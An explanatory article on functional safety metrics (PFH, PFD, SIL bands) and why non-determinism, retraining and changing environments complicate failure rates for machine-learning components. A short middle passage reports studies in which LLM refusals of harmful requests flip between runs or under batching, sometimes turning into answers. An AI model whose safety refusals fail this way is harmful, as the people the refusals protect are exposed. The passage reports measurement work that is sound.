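# Failure Rates for Machine-Learning Components: Why Non-Determinism and Changing Environments Complicate Functional Safety Metrics

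## What a dangerous failure rate measures and what it assumes

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment, such as the sensor, controller and brake that halt a machine, or the valve that shuts off a gas line. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Standards for machinery, railways and road vehicles build on it. Engineers who work to these standards estimate how often protective equipment fails in a way that leaves people exposed, usually as a rate per hour. This measure was developed for hardware that breaks. Developers now want to use machine learning in the same protective roles, where the meaning of the rate is much less clear.

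Suppose a factory robot arm has a camera above it. A program examines each image, and the controller cuts power to the arm when a person comes within two metres. The buyer requires this system to fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours. That is about 1,140 years, too long to check the claim by watching one robot. A thousand robots running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours in a year, so the fleet should average slightly less than one dangerous failure a year. A dangerous failure need not injure anyone, because the camera may freeze while nobody is near the arm.

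### The terms and the bands

A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. Here the function is "stop the arm when a person comes within two metres" and the safe state is the arm at a standstill. The standard's volume of definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), notes that in some situations a safe state exists only while the equipment is continuously controlled, as with an aircraft in flight.

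A dangerous failure prevents the safety function from working when it is needed. A safe failure triggers the function unnecessarily, as when the robot arm stops although no one is there. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Failures and Failure Classification* that a safe failure can disrupt production without reducing safety. A camera that raises false alarms all day may therefore have a very low dangerous failure rate. Counting failures also requires a performance requirement, as their example of a shutdown valve shows. If the valve must close within 15 seconds, a valve that closes in 16 has failed. For the robot, someone has to set the distance and the stopping time before anyone can count failures.

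Two measures express how often dangerous failures happen. PFH, from "probability of dangerous failure per hour", applies to functions in frequent or continuous use. PFD, the probability of dangerous failure on demand, applies to functions used rarely. The dividing line is about one demand a year. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report with formulas for calculating PFH, covers functions that receive at least that many. The robot's camera receives far more, so PFH applies to it.

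IEC 61508 sorts both measures into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each level also brings a set of required development measures.

| Level | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | Average PFD (per demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The buyer's "less than once in ten million hours" is a PFH below 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to SIL 3. The lower limit of SIL 4, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is a cap on claims and does not require a function to fail at least once in a billion hours. IEC regards this rate as the best that a relatively complex system can currently achieve, and allows no stronger target for a single safety-related system.

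Despite its name, PFH is a frequency. It is measured in failures per hour, so unlike a probability, it has a unit and can exceed one. A very bad sensor could have a PFH of three. IEC dropped the word "probability" from the definition but kept the abbreviation. Treating PFH as a probability makes little difference over a single hour, because for a rate as small as 10⁻⁷ the expected number of failures and the probability of at least one are almost equal. Over a working life, the two can differ. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, the expected number of failures over twenty years of operation is 1.75, while the probability of at least one is 0.83.

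PFH is also an average over a period, so it can hide hours when dangerous failures are much more frequent. If all the dangerous failures behind a PFH of 10⁻⁷ fall in one percent of the hours, such as those with low winter sun, the frequency during those hours is 10⁻⁵. A person who approaches the arm then is exposed to a dangerous failure rate 100 times higher than the PFH suggests.

By contrast, IEC defines PFD as unavailability, the probability that the item is not in a state to perform its function when a demand arrives. Suppose a shutdown valve jams at a rate of λ per hour, and nobody notices until a technician tests it, which happens every τ hours. The chance that the valve has jammed within t hours of passing a test is about λt, so the average over the interval is about λτ/2. With λ at 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test once a year, the average PFD is about 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band.

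This treats a failure as a state that lasts. The valve jams at some unknown moment and stays jammed until a test or a demand reveals it. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that a program that gives a wrong answer was available the whole time. If it can restart between demands, its PFD under the standard's wording is zero, however often it errs. That reading may be slightly too strict, since a note to the definition also counts failures that a demand itself causes. Unlike the jammed valve, the camera's program is running both before and after it misses a crouching person. PFH suits such a case better, because ISO treats it as the average frequency of unmet demands.

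### How engineers obtain a figure for hardware

The usual calculation assumes a constant failure rate, λ, which means that an item that works now has the same chance of failing in the next hour whatever its age. The probability that it survives for t hours is then e^(−λt), and its mean time to failure is 1/λ. Manufacturers often quote λ in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours.

A single channel is a chain of elements in which the failure of any one defeats the whole. If the elements fail independently, their survival probabilities multiply, which means that their rates add:

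λ(channel) = λ(camera) + λ(computer) + λ(power switch)

Self-tests catch some dangerous failures as they occur. If the controller then stops the arm at once, those failures do no harm. For a simple single channel that works this way, with prompt and reliable self-tests, PFH therefore equals the rate of dangerous undetected failures.

In an example with invented figures, the camera contributes 200 FIT of dangerous failures, the computer 500 and the switch that cuts the power 100. The total is 800 FIT, or 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which gives a mean time to dangerous failure of roughly 143 years. Self-tests find 90 percent of these failures, leaving 80 FIT undetected, so the PFH is 8 × 10⁻⁸ and the channel meets the buyer's limit. Strictly, PFH is an average over the operating period T, which for a channel without repair is (1 − e^(−λT))/T. Over twenty years that gives 7.94 × 10⁻⁸, so using λ instead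 is slightly cautious, overstating PFH by less than one percent.

The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 caps the mean time to dangerous failure for a channel like this one at 100 years, which means its rate cannot be taken as lower than 1,142 FIT. With that rate in the simplified sum, the undetected part rises to 114 FIT, and the design no longer meets the limit. The cap is meant to make designers who need high integrity build in redundancy and testing rather than rely on adding up optimistic component data.

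The power switch needs separate treatment because it wears out with use. Its manufacturer states the number of operations, B, by which a tenth of such switches will have failed dangerously. Engineers turn this into a substitute constant rate of n/(10B), where n is the number of operations per hour, and replace the switch before it reaches B. (The ten comes from solving 1 − e^(−λt) = 0.1, which gives a λt of about 0.105, rounded to 0.1.) With B at 20 million and 20 stops an hour, the rate is the 100 FIT used above. If the factory opens a walkway beside the robot and people trigger 60 stops an hour, the switch's rate triples, the channel total reaches 1,000 FIT, and the undetected part is exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour. The design no longer meets "less than once in ten million hours", though every component is the same as before. Even a hardware rate can therefore depend on how people use the equipment,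 although in hardware a simple formula describes the dependence.

What the sum leaves out entirely is the program that recognises people.

### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 divides all failures into two classes. A random hardware failure, such as the failure of a worn-out memory chip, results from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a fault in specification, design or manufacture whenever the triggering conditions occur. All software failures are systematic. If the robot's program miscalculates distance when one person stands partly behind another, every robot with that program will fail in that situation until the design is changed, even if its computer is replaced.

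The PFH calculation counts only random hardware failures. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, the committee that drew up the categories reasoned that a design change could fix a systematic failure permanently, leaving no failure to assign a rate to. IEC's stated reason is different: the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets a developer claim the target figure for a safety function once all the standard's requirements are met. For software, those requirements are prescribed methods of specification, design, review and testing, which become stricter as the SIL rises. IEC's 2025 draft of a third edition keeps this wording almost unchanged and adds a scope clause on artificial intelligence. Final voting on that edition closed on November 13, 2026, according to IEC's 2026 catalogue entry.

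The arrangement has critics who know it well. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call it an apparent oddity that software receives a SIL, and with it a reliability target, while nobody has to demonstrate that the software reaches the target. They think such demonstrations should be routine and know of very few. (The difficulty is considerable, since supporting a rate of 10⁻⁷ at 95 percent confidence takes some thirty million failure-free hours.)

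Systematic failures also have a rate. The program with the distance fault always responds to the same input in the same way, but the inputs arrive unpredictably. If two people overlap in the dangerous way once in 50,000 hours on average, dangerous failures occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The chapter on modes of operation makes this argument against those who reject the use of statistics for software, and Lundteigen and Rausand likewise accept that a systematic fault with a random trigger can count as random. The rate depends on both the program and its surroundings, so if the shift pattern changes and people work in pairs, the rate rises even though the code is the same.

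The case for development measures is therefore practical. Developers seldom know what triggers the remaining faults, because they would have removed the faults if they did. But leaving these failures out of the sum can understate the failure rate in operation. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that failure rates in operation are often higher than manufacturers suggest. Manufacturers report mainly random failures during the equipment's useful life, while users also experience wear-out and systematic faults that the development measures missed.

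### Learned models and the conditions they meet

A learned model is a function that developers fit to data rather than write as explicit rules. In a neural network, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce the errors on a set of training examples (National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025). For the robot, the examples might be factory images that annotators have marked "person" or "no person". Nobody writes down what a person looks like, so a reviewer has no line of code to compare with a specification.

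A demand is one occasion on which the component must respond correctly. If each demand has the same probability p of a dangerous failure and r demands arrive per hour, dangerous failures occur at r × p per hour. The acceptable value of p therefore depends on what counts as a demand. Suppose the camera delivers ten images a second. If every image counts as a demand, and every error as dangerous, the buyer's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows an error probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per image. But a person missed in one image and detected in the next, a tenth of a second later, may be in no danger. If a demand is instead one approach by a person, and there are 20 approaches an hour, the limit becomes 5 × 10⁻⁹ per approach, which is 1,800 times the per-image limit for the same robot and the same protection.

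For this reason, a comparison in the National Academies report needs care. The report compares an error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards expect of critical subsystems, and judges the gap essentially impossible to bridge by statistical learning alone. The first figure is per photograph, while the second is a target for a safety function, and most errors on ImageNet would endanger nobody. The gap is certainly very large, but its true size depends on how many images there are per demand and on which errors matter.

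An operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that a system meets in use. It may cover, for example, how often people approach, from which side, in what clothing and in what light. Any failure rate for software assumes a particular profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future profile must be identical, not merely similar, to the one under which the evidence was collected. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that stops its normal function. Records of ordinary use contain no instance of the input that switches this mode on. If a new customer's data match those records except that this input occasionally occurs, the customer will see failures that could not have been predicted from the records.

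An operational design domain requires less information because it states the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, without necessarily stating how often each occurs. "Daytime driving on dry freeways" is an example for a self-driving car, and "indoors, between 200 and 1,000 lux" might be one for the robot. Two factories can both lie within the robot's domain but have very different profiles, and so different failure rates.

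Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which it is used. New overalls in a colour absent from the training images would be an example. So would a rise in the share of night work from five percent to fifty, even if every image resembled something in the training set. Either can change the failure rate, the first by giving the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, and the second only by changing how much night work counts toward the average.

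### What the figure takes for granted

When an engineer writes 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour on a data sheet, five assumptions come with it.

A dangerous failure rate assumes that the item stays the same. ISO's calculation assumes perfect repair, after which a component returns to service with its original failure rate. Software cannot be repaired in this sense, because a corrected program is a new item with no history of its own. According to the National Academies, safety-critical systems should ideally capture unfamiliar inputs so that developers can add them to the training data and retrain the model. Each retraining may well improve the model, but it also replaces the item that the old failure rate described.

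A dangerous failure rate assumes that operating conditions stay as stated, and that the right conditions were stated in the first place. Ladkin and Littlewood report an assessment in which the developer had explicitly tried to avoid any dependence on satellite positioning signals and assured the assessors that the program had none. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended, which showed that satellite reception was an unstated operating condition.

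A dangerous failure rate is assumed to be constant over time. This is a fair approximation for electronics in mid-life, and ISO accepts it for parts that wear, provided their service life is limited. Lundteigen and Rausand remark that engineers also use it where it is not quite true. The approximation holds for hardware partly because people replace parts such as switches before they wear out. A replacement schedule cannot prevent the changes in failure rate that dusk or a busy season can cause in a machine-learning component.

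Calculations for layers of protection multiply failure probabilities, which assumes that the failures are independent. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, stresses that the multiplication requires this independence, which complex systems often lack. Two cameras that each miss one approach in a thousand will both miss the same approach once in a million if their errors are unrelated. If both feed copies of one model from nearly the same angle, the true figure may be close to one in a thousand. Hardware engineers allow for shared causes with a correction factor, which the simplified method in ISO 13849-1 sets at 2 percent. Failures can also be related over time. If a person crouches in front of the robot's camera for ten seconds, the camera takes a hundred images, and a model that misses the person in the first will quite likely miss them in many of the rest.

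Finally, a dangerous failure rate assumes that someone can recognise a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood make perfect failure detection a condition of any statistical claim, meaning that the record must include every failure and no false ones. A dead camera is easy to find, but when a model misses a person who then walks past unharmed, the log contains a "no person" output and an arm in normal motion, just as it would if the floor had been empty. Finding that miss requires a second source of information, such as another sensor or a human reviewer, and the failure count can be no more accurate than that source.

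## Why a learned model's failure rate varies

Engineers often say that failure rates do not suit learned models because the models are non-deterministic, a term that covers several different properties. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes learning-based algorithms as "fundamentally stochastic" and classical ones as essentially deterministic. However, the white paper covers only models whose training ends before they enter service, and an ordinary image classifier of this kind has no random step after training. The training itself is random because it usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order. Two training runs can therefore produce different models, although the customer receives only one.

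### A frozen model repeats its errors

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, which deals with aircraft systems, Pai (2025) calls a trained model static if it does not keep learning in use. Such a model is also deterministic, because the same input always produces the same response. Its responses are therefore systematic, meaning that if it gets an input wrong once, it gets that input wrong every time. A network without feedback loops is also stateless, so earlier images do not affect its response to the current one.

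By these definitions, the errors of a frozen model are systematic failures in the sense of IEC 61508. Suppose the robot's camera delivers the same image of a crouching person a thousand times. The model will miss the person either every time or never, so testing the image again yields no new information, and restarting the computer doesn't fix the error.

Pai's definitions describe a mathematical function, which a computer can only approximate with rounded numbers. Ladkin (2019) made this point in *Failure Modes in ML*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, disagreeing with a colleague who had called machine-learning failures deterministic. He wrote that networks calculate with floating-point numbers "by the trillion" and doubted that anyone could determine the effect of the rounding errors, but researchers have since measured it.

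### Randomness while the model runs

Some models use random numbers on purpose. A large language model (LLM) produces text one small unit, or token, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. Some robot controllers use a stochastic policy, which means they draw their next action from a probability distribution.

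*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how this affects whether an LLM refuses or answers a harmful request. Llama 3.1 8B's decisions flipped between runs at a rate of 5.1 percent at temperature 0 and 23.6 percent at temperature 1. The instability was concentrated in a minority of the 876 prompts, and 14.3 percent fell below the study's threshold for a stable decision.

A computer generates "random" numbers by a formula from a starting value, the seed, so reusing the seed repeats the same draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that lets a user set a seed for each request. This helps developers reproduce and investigate an error, but it does not make errors rarer.

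The flips at temperature 0 are more surprising, since the software doesn't sample at random at that setting. One possible cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step, but canceling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. A large network performs billions of additions for each output, and the software chooses an order that keeps the processor busy.

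In an experiment reported in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), engineers gave a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

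The engineers traced the differences to other users' requests. A server processes several people's requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch determines the order of the additions. Batch size rises and falls with traffic. When the engineers installed routines that add in a fixed order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent for its own version.

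Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a small LLM's top-ranked next token. They ran the model on fixed passages of text, first one at a time and then in batches of 32, and the token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 percent). When they repeated the unbatched run, it never changed. All 62 changes came where the two leading tokens were nearly tied, which was the case at only 4.3 percent of steps. With 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, they found no changes. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that batching switches the calculation between a few fixed routes rather than adding true noise.

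A single changed token can alter everything that follows it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with zero for 32-bit numbers. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers have a large effect on the score. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in the 16-bit format was about one percentage point.

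Safety depends on which decisions change and in which direction. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batching affects an LLM's refusal of harmful requests. Automated scoring suggested that it did, but a manual review of 63 candidate cases confirmed only 17, which implies a rate of about 0.16 percent. When Kadadekar reran 55 candidates, 22 changed again on standard software and none did on software that adds numbers in a fixed order. In a wider test of 15 models, 159 changes turned an answer into a refusal and 81 turned a refusal into an answer. If refusing is the safety function, only the 81 resemble dangerous failures, while the 159 are closer to safe failures, such as the robot arm stopping when nobody is there.

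The robot's camera has more in common with the small image classifier that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran on Raspberry Pi computers in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*. On one computer, switching the software component that performs the calculations changed the numerical outputs for all 1,000 test images but changed none of the predicted labels. With no label changes in 1,000 images, the true rate could still be up to about 0.3 percent. When they converted the model to 8-bit integers, the outputs were identical to the last bit on all four devices and with both components. Integer sums are the same in any order unless an intermediate result exceeds its limit, which can happen with one instruction on the x86 processors common in PCs.

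A designer who needs repeatable outputs can therefore often get them by giving up some speed or precision. But according to *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025), many programs for graphics processors let the order of additions depend on which part of the chip finishes first, and this alone can cause an unchanged input to be misclassified. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that verifying a floating-point network mathematically also requires knowing the order of all its operations. A proof about the ideal function may not hold for the program that runs on the robot.

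### Models that change

A model that learns in use may respond differently to the same input an hour later, even without any randomness. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes a NASA project that followed a 1989 accident in which an airliner lost all its aerodynamic controls. NASA fitted an MD-11 airliner with a neural network that turned the pilots' usual control movements into engine thrust commands. Engineers had trained the network beforehand, but it continued to adapt during flight, so test results from before take-off no longer described its behaviour an hour later. ISO and IEC's joint technical report on AI, issued in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), states more generally that continuous improvement moves a model's behaviour away from what engineers tested.

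More commonly, a developer retrains the model and releases a new version. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) argue in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that engineers must then revalidate the whole system, because they cannot trace the effects of retraining to particular parts of the model. In a conventional program, engineers can often show that a change to one module does not affect the others.

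The failure rate also applies to the whole item, not only to the model. For an LLM service, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) counts the standing instructions, sampling settings, document retrieval, filters and routing as parts of the item, along with the model's parameters. A change to any of these can invalidate earlier evidence, and it may go unnoticed. In one of their preliminary experiments, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a particular calculation component, but the software used a different one without giving an error message.

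### Small changes in the input

Even a frozen model with exact arithmetic can seem random. Photographs of a motionless scene always differ slightly, because the camera's sensor adds noise and the lighting flickers. If the model can barely recognise a person in the scene, these differences may be enough to switch its output between "person" and "no person", even though someone standing nearby sees no change.

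An image classifier may give different labels to two images that a person cannot tell apart, and an LLM may answer one wording of a question correctly and an equivalent wording wrongly. Zhao contrasts this with a pocket calculator that ignores spaces, which gives the same answer to "17+25" and "17 + 25". Zhao also cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's layout but not its meaning altered one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. How much this matters in service depends on which layouts people use.

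A fatal accident in 2018 involved unstable outputs. An experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Ladkin recounts that the car's sensors had detected her, but the system kept changing and resetting its classification of her in the last five seconds. A human observer would have seen a woman with a bicycle the whole time.

Machine-learning researchers usually study this kind of fragility separately from ordinary errors. Pai proposes treating it as a sign that developers have described the inputs badly. If noisy or blurred images occur in use, they belong in the operational profile, and the model's errors on them count toward its failure probability like any other errors.

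### The formula that links a fixed model to a probability

Let x be a possible input and P(x) the probability that it is the next one the model meets. Let I(x) equal 1 if the model fails dangerously on x, and 0 if it does not. The probability of a dangerous failure on the next demand is then:

p = Σ P(x) × I(x), summed over all inputs x

Pai defines a learned model's failure probability this way, counting every wrong response as a failure. Zhao gives the same formula for conventional safety software but counts only dangerous failures. I(x) is deterministic, so the probability comes entirely from P(x), as with the distance fault in the hand-written program.

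Suppose that 97 percent of the people who approach the robot walk upright, 2.99 percent crouch in the open, and 0.01 percent crouch behind a pallet. The model detects everyone in the first two groups and misses everyone behind a pallet. (In real groups, images would vary, and the model would detect some people and miss others.) The sum is 0.97 × 0 + 0.0299 × 0 + 0.0001 × 1, so p is 10⁻⁴ per approach. At 20 approaches an hour, the dangerous failure rate is 2 × 10⁻³ per hour.

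For a model with random outputs, a probability takes the place of the 0 or 1. Let e(x) be the chance that the model fails dangerously when it receives x:

p = Σ P(x) × e(x), summed over all inputs x

If a random model misses half of the people behind the pallet, e(x) is 0.5 for that group and p is 5 × 10⁻⁵. A random model therefore still has a failure rate. Estimating p takes no more tests than it would for a deterministic model, provided that testers draw each input independently from the operational profile and run it once. Randomness matters more when testing a particular input, because one run shows whether a deterministic model fails on it, while a random model needs many runs. After a failure, a second attempt at the same image may succeed with a random model, but never with a deterministic one.

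Both versions of the formula can account for batching. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server is deterministic if its input is defined as all users' requests together. I(x) is then 0 or 1 again. If x is only one user's request, the other users' traffic is a source of randomness and enters e(x). The failure probability is the same in both cases, so part of the disagreement over whether such a model is random is about what counts as its input.

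At r demands per hour, the hourly failure rate is again r × p. The model determines I(x) or e(x), and the site determines P(x) and r, so a manufacturer who knows only the model cannot calculate the rate. Retraining changes I(x), so each version needs its own sum. A change of site, season or working practice alters P(x), and Pai therefore treats the failure probability as constant only while the input distribution remains stable.

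### One model in clear air and in fog

Imagine a camera system that stops a harbour crane when a person walks under the load. The figures are invented. In clear air the system fails dangerously at 10⁻⁸ per hour, and in fog at 10⁻⁴ per hour, because the model misses people whose outlines are faint. If fog is present for a fraction f of the hours, the average rate is:

rate = (1 − f) × 10⁻⁸ + f × 10⁻⁴

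| Share of hours with fog | Hours of fog a year | Dangerous failures per hour | PFH band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.4 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 0.1% | 8.8 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 5% | 438 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |

A crane's system falls in the SIL 3 band at a harbour with fog in 0.05 percent of hours, but in the SIL 1 band at a harbour with fog in 5 percent of hours, where its failure rate is more than 80 times as high. The cranes at both harbours run the same model on the same computer. At the clearer harbour, another four and a half hours of fog in a year would move the rate into the SIL 2 band.

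Even at the clearer harbour, where fog is present for only one hour in 2,000, it accounts for 83 percent of the dangerous failures. If developers cut the model's failure rate in clear air tenfold, the harbour's overall rate would fall only from 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁸. If they tested the crane only during a clear summer, even a perfect measurement would give 10⁻⁸, a sixth of the true rate for the clearer harbour and about one five-hundredth of the rate for the foggy one.

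*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) suggests handling such differences as engineers handle hardware whose failure probability varies with temperature. The comparison works for the crane because the example assumes that everyone knows fog is the problem, how often it occurs and how badly the model performs in it. Temperature is also a single quantity that a thermometer can measure, whereas a real model's failures may depend on a combination of wet ground, low sun and a dark coat that nobody may have thought to record.

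### How far ordinary software is different

An engineer could object that all this is equally true of ordinary software, including the hand-written distance program. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use on average. Whether such a fault matters depends on how often a customer's work triggers it. Rounding errors and software updates also affect ordinary software.

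The objection is right in principle, and the formula for p is the same for both kinds of program, but there are large differences of degree between them.

The most basic reason is that a learned model's task often cannot be completely specified. For a controller that shuts a valve, an engineer can write "close when the pressure exceeds 10 bar", but no equally complete rule exists for recognising a person. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that the tests engineers derive from a learned model's requirements cannot be comprehensive, and that the model's outputs can be wrong even when developers have followed a reliable process. When the valve controller fails, by contrast, an investigator can usually find a mistake in the specification, design or code. Ladkin adds that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings are hard to analyse, and engineers usually regard trained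 networks as software of this kind.

Ordinary software lets testers group inputs into equivalence classes, sets of inputs that the program handles the same way. If a valve controller runs the same branch of code for every pressure below 10 bar, a test at 5 bar also covers 4 and 6 bar. Testers can then concentrate on the boundary, perhaps testing 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 bar. Morikawa and Matsubara state that neither technique can be applied to a learned model. A correct response to one image of a crouching person does not guarantee a correct response to another, and no line in the code marks where the model's answer changes.

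Small input changes can also change how an ordinary program behaves. The valve controller is meant to react differently to 9.99 and 10.01 bar, and a calculator ignores spaces only because a programmer made it do so. But the programmer knows where those thresholds are. A learned image model's boundary between "person" and "no person" depends on thousands or millions of pixel values at once, and its developers can examine the boundary only by trying inputs.

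A learned model is in one respect easier to assess than conventional safety software, because its developers normally estimate an error rate during development, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) notes in discussing the road-vehicle safety standard. Developers of conventional safety software seldom measure one. However, the estimate has only a statistical guarantee, and training covers only some of the inputs the model may receive.

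These differences make a change of environment harder to deal with. If an engineer has shown that the valve controller responds correctly to every pressure in its range, then I(x) is 0 throughout that range, and the controller's failure probability stays at zero however the plant's pressures shift within it. But the camera's developers know I(x) only for the images they have tested. Any shift in P(x) can give more weight to images on which the model fails, and the developers may be unable to tell in advance whether it will.

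## The view that a learned model can be given a share of the failure budget

One response to these difficulties is to keep the metric and add the learned model to the calculation. In the robot example, the channel's failure rate is the sum of the rates for the camera, the computer and the power switch, and the program that recognises people is missing. An engineer could enter it as a fourth term:

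λ(channel) = λ(camera) + λ(computer) + λ(power switch) + λ(model)

The buyer's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour then works as a failure budget, and the model may use whatever the hardware leaves over. Braband and Schäbe (2020) proposed this in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. Braband works for Siemens Mobility, which supplies railway equipment, and Schäbe for TÜV Rheinland, which assesses such equipment.

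### The case for a statistical component

Braband and Schäbe start from how analysts choose a SIL. Analysts ask what could happen if the control system gave a wrong output, how bad it would be and what else might prevent the harm. They treat the control system as a black box, so it doesn't matter whether it contains relays, hand-written code or a neural network. A learned model with a safety task therefore needs a SIL like any other control system with one, and only the method of showing that it meets the SIL may have to differ.

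The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward, but Braband and Schäbe argue that this entry does not apply to a learned model that performs the control task itself. They point out that the entry concerns AI used to correct faults, and that it is next to an entry on systems that reconfigure themselves while running. A control system that rearranges itself after a fault would be unpredictable, but a model that performs the control task is not a reaction to a fault. This is a fair reading of the table, though it removes an apparent prohibition without supplying a method for giving the model a share of the failure budget.

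The standard requires systems to be predictable. For conventional equipment, this means that development measures make systematic failures negligible and good hardware makes random ones rare. Braband and Schäbe argue mainly that a learned model need only be "statistically predictable". Its answer to a particular image need not be foreseeable, as long as the rate of dangerous answers is known and low enough. Its errors then count toward the random dangerous failures, and the designer reserves part of that budget for them.

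They attribute these errors to random behaviour of the software itself, which is wrong for a frozen model that always gives the same answer to the same image. But the proposal does not depend on that explanation. If the inputs arrive unpredictably, a deterministic model also has a failure probability, p = Σ P(x) × I(x), and the sum for the channel can use it regardless of where the randomness comes from.

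A fair comparison with conventional software, which contributes nothing to the PFH sum, also supports giving a learned model a share of the failure budget. Conventional software does fail, but developers seldom measure how often. Even an imperfect measured rate for a learned model would give the buyer more information than an assumed zero. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* makes this claim openly, calling its approach more ambitious than current practice for conventional car software. It proposes using a generalization error bound, an upper limit on the model's true error rate. The bound is the error rate on the training data plus an allowance for the model's complexity, the amount of data and the desired confidence. For deep networks in 2020, the allowance was so large that even the best bounds exceeded the measured errors by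 orders of magnitude.

Braband and Schäbe are cautious about what a good statistical fit shows. They compare training a network to drawing a straight line through points on a graph, and illustrate the risk with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The usual summary statistics are the same to two decimal places for all four sets, yet a straight line suits only one of them. Another set follows a curve, one has a single stray point that tilts the line, and in the last a single distant point determines the slope. A learned model can have the same problems, and with thousands of input dimensions nobody can find them by looking at a plot.

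Universal approximation theorems partly address the problem of a wrong curve. They show that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if the layer is large enough. Braband and Schäbe suggest that a developer could rely on such a theorem after showing that a continuous function separates the classes. However, the theorem guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

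### A budget for telling left from right

To show how the budget would work, Braband and Schäbe describe a system that classifies objects as "left" or "right" from a single measured number. They assume that the measurements for each class follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The left class has mean m and standard deviation σ, and the system answers "right" whenever the measurement exceeds a threshold z. Only a left object classified as "right" is dangerous. For the robot, "left" might mean that a person is in the danger zone and "right" that nobody is. The probability of the dangerous error is:

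α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the developers knew m and σ exactly, they could set α to any value by moving z. In practice they have to estimate both from a sample, so they use cautious confidence bounds, each of which has a probability γ of being wrong. Braband and Schäbe add the error probabilities of both bounds to the failure probability α, which gives α + 2γ.

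At SIL 1 the average PFD may not exceed 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm. They then divide the algorithm's share of 0.05 into an α of 0.025 and two γ values of 0.0125 each.

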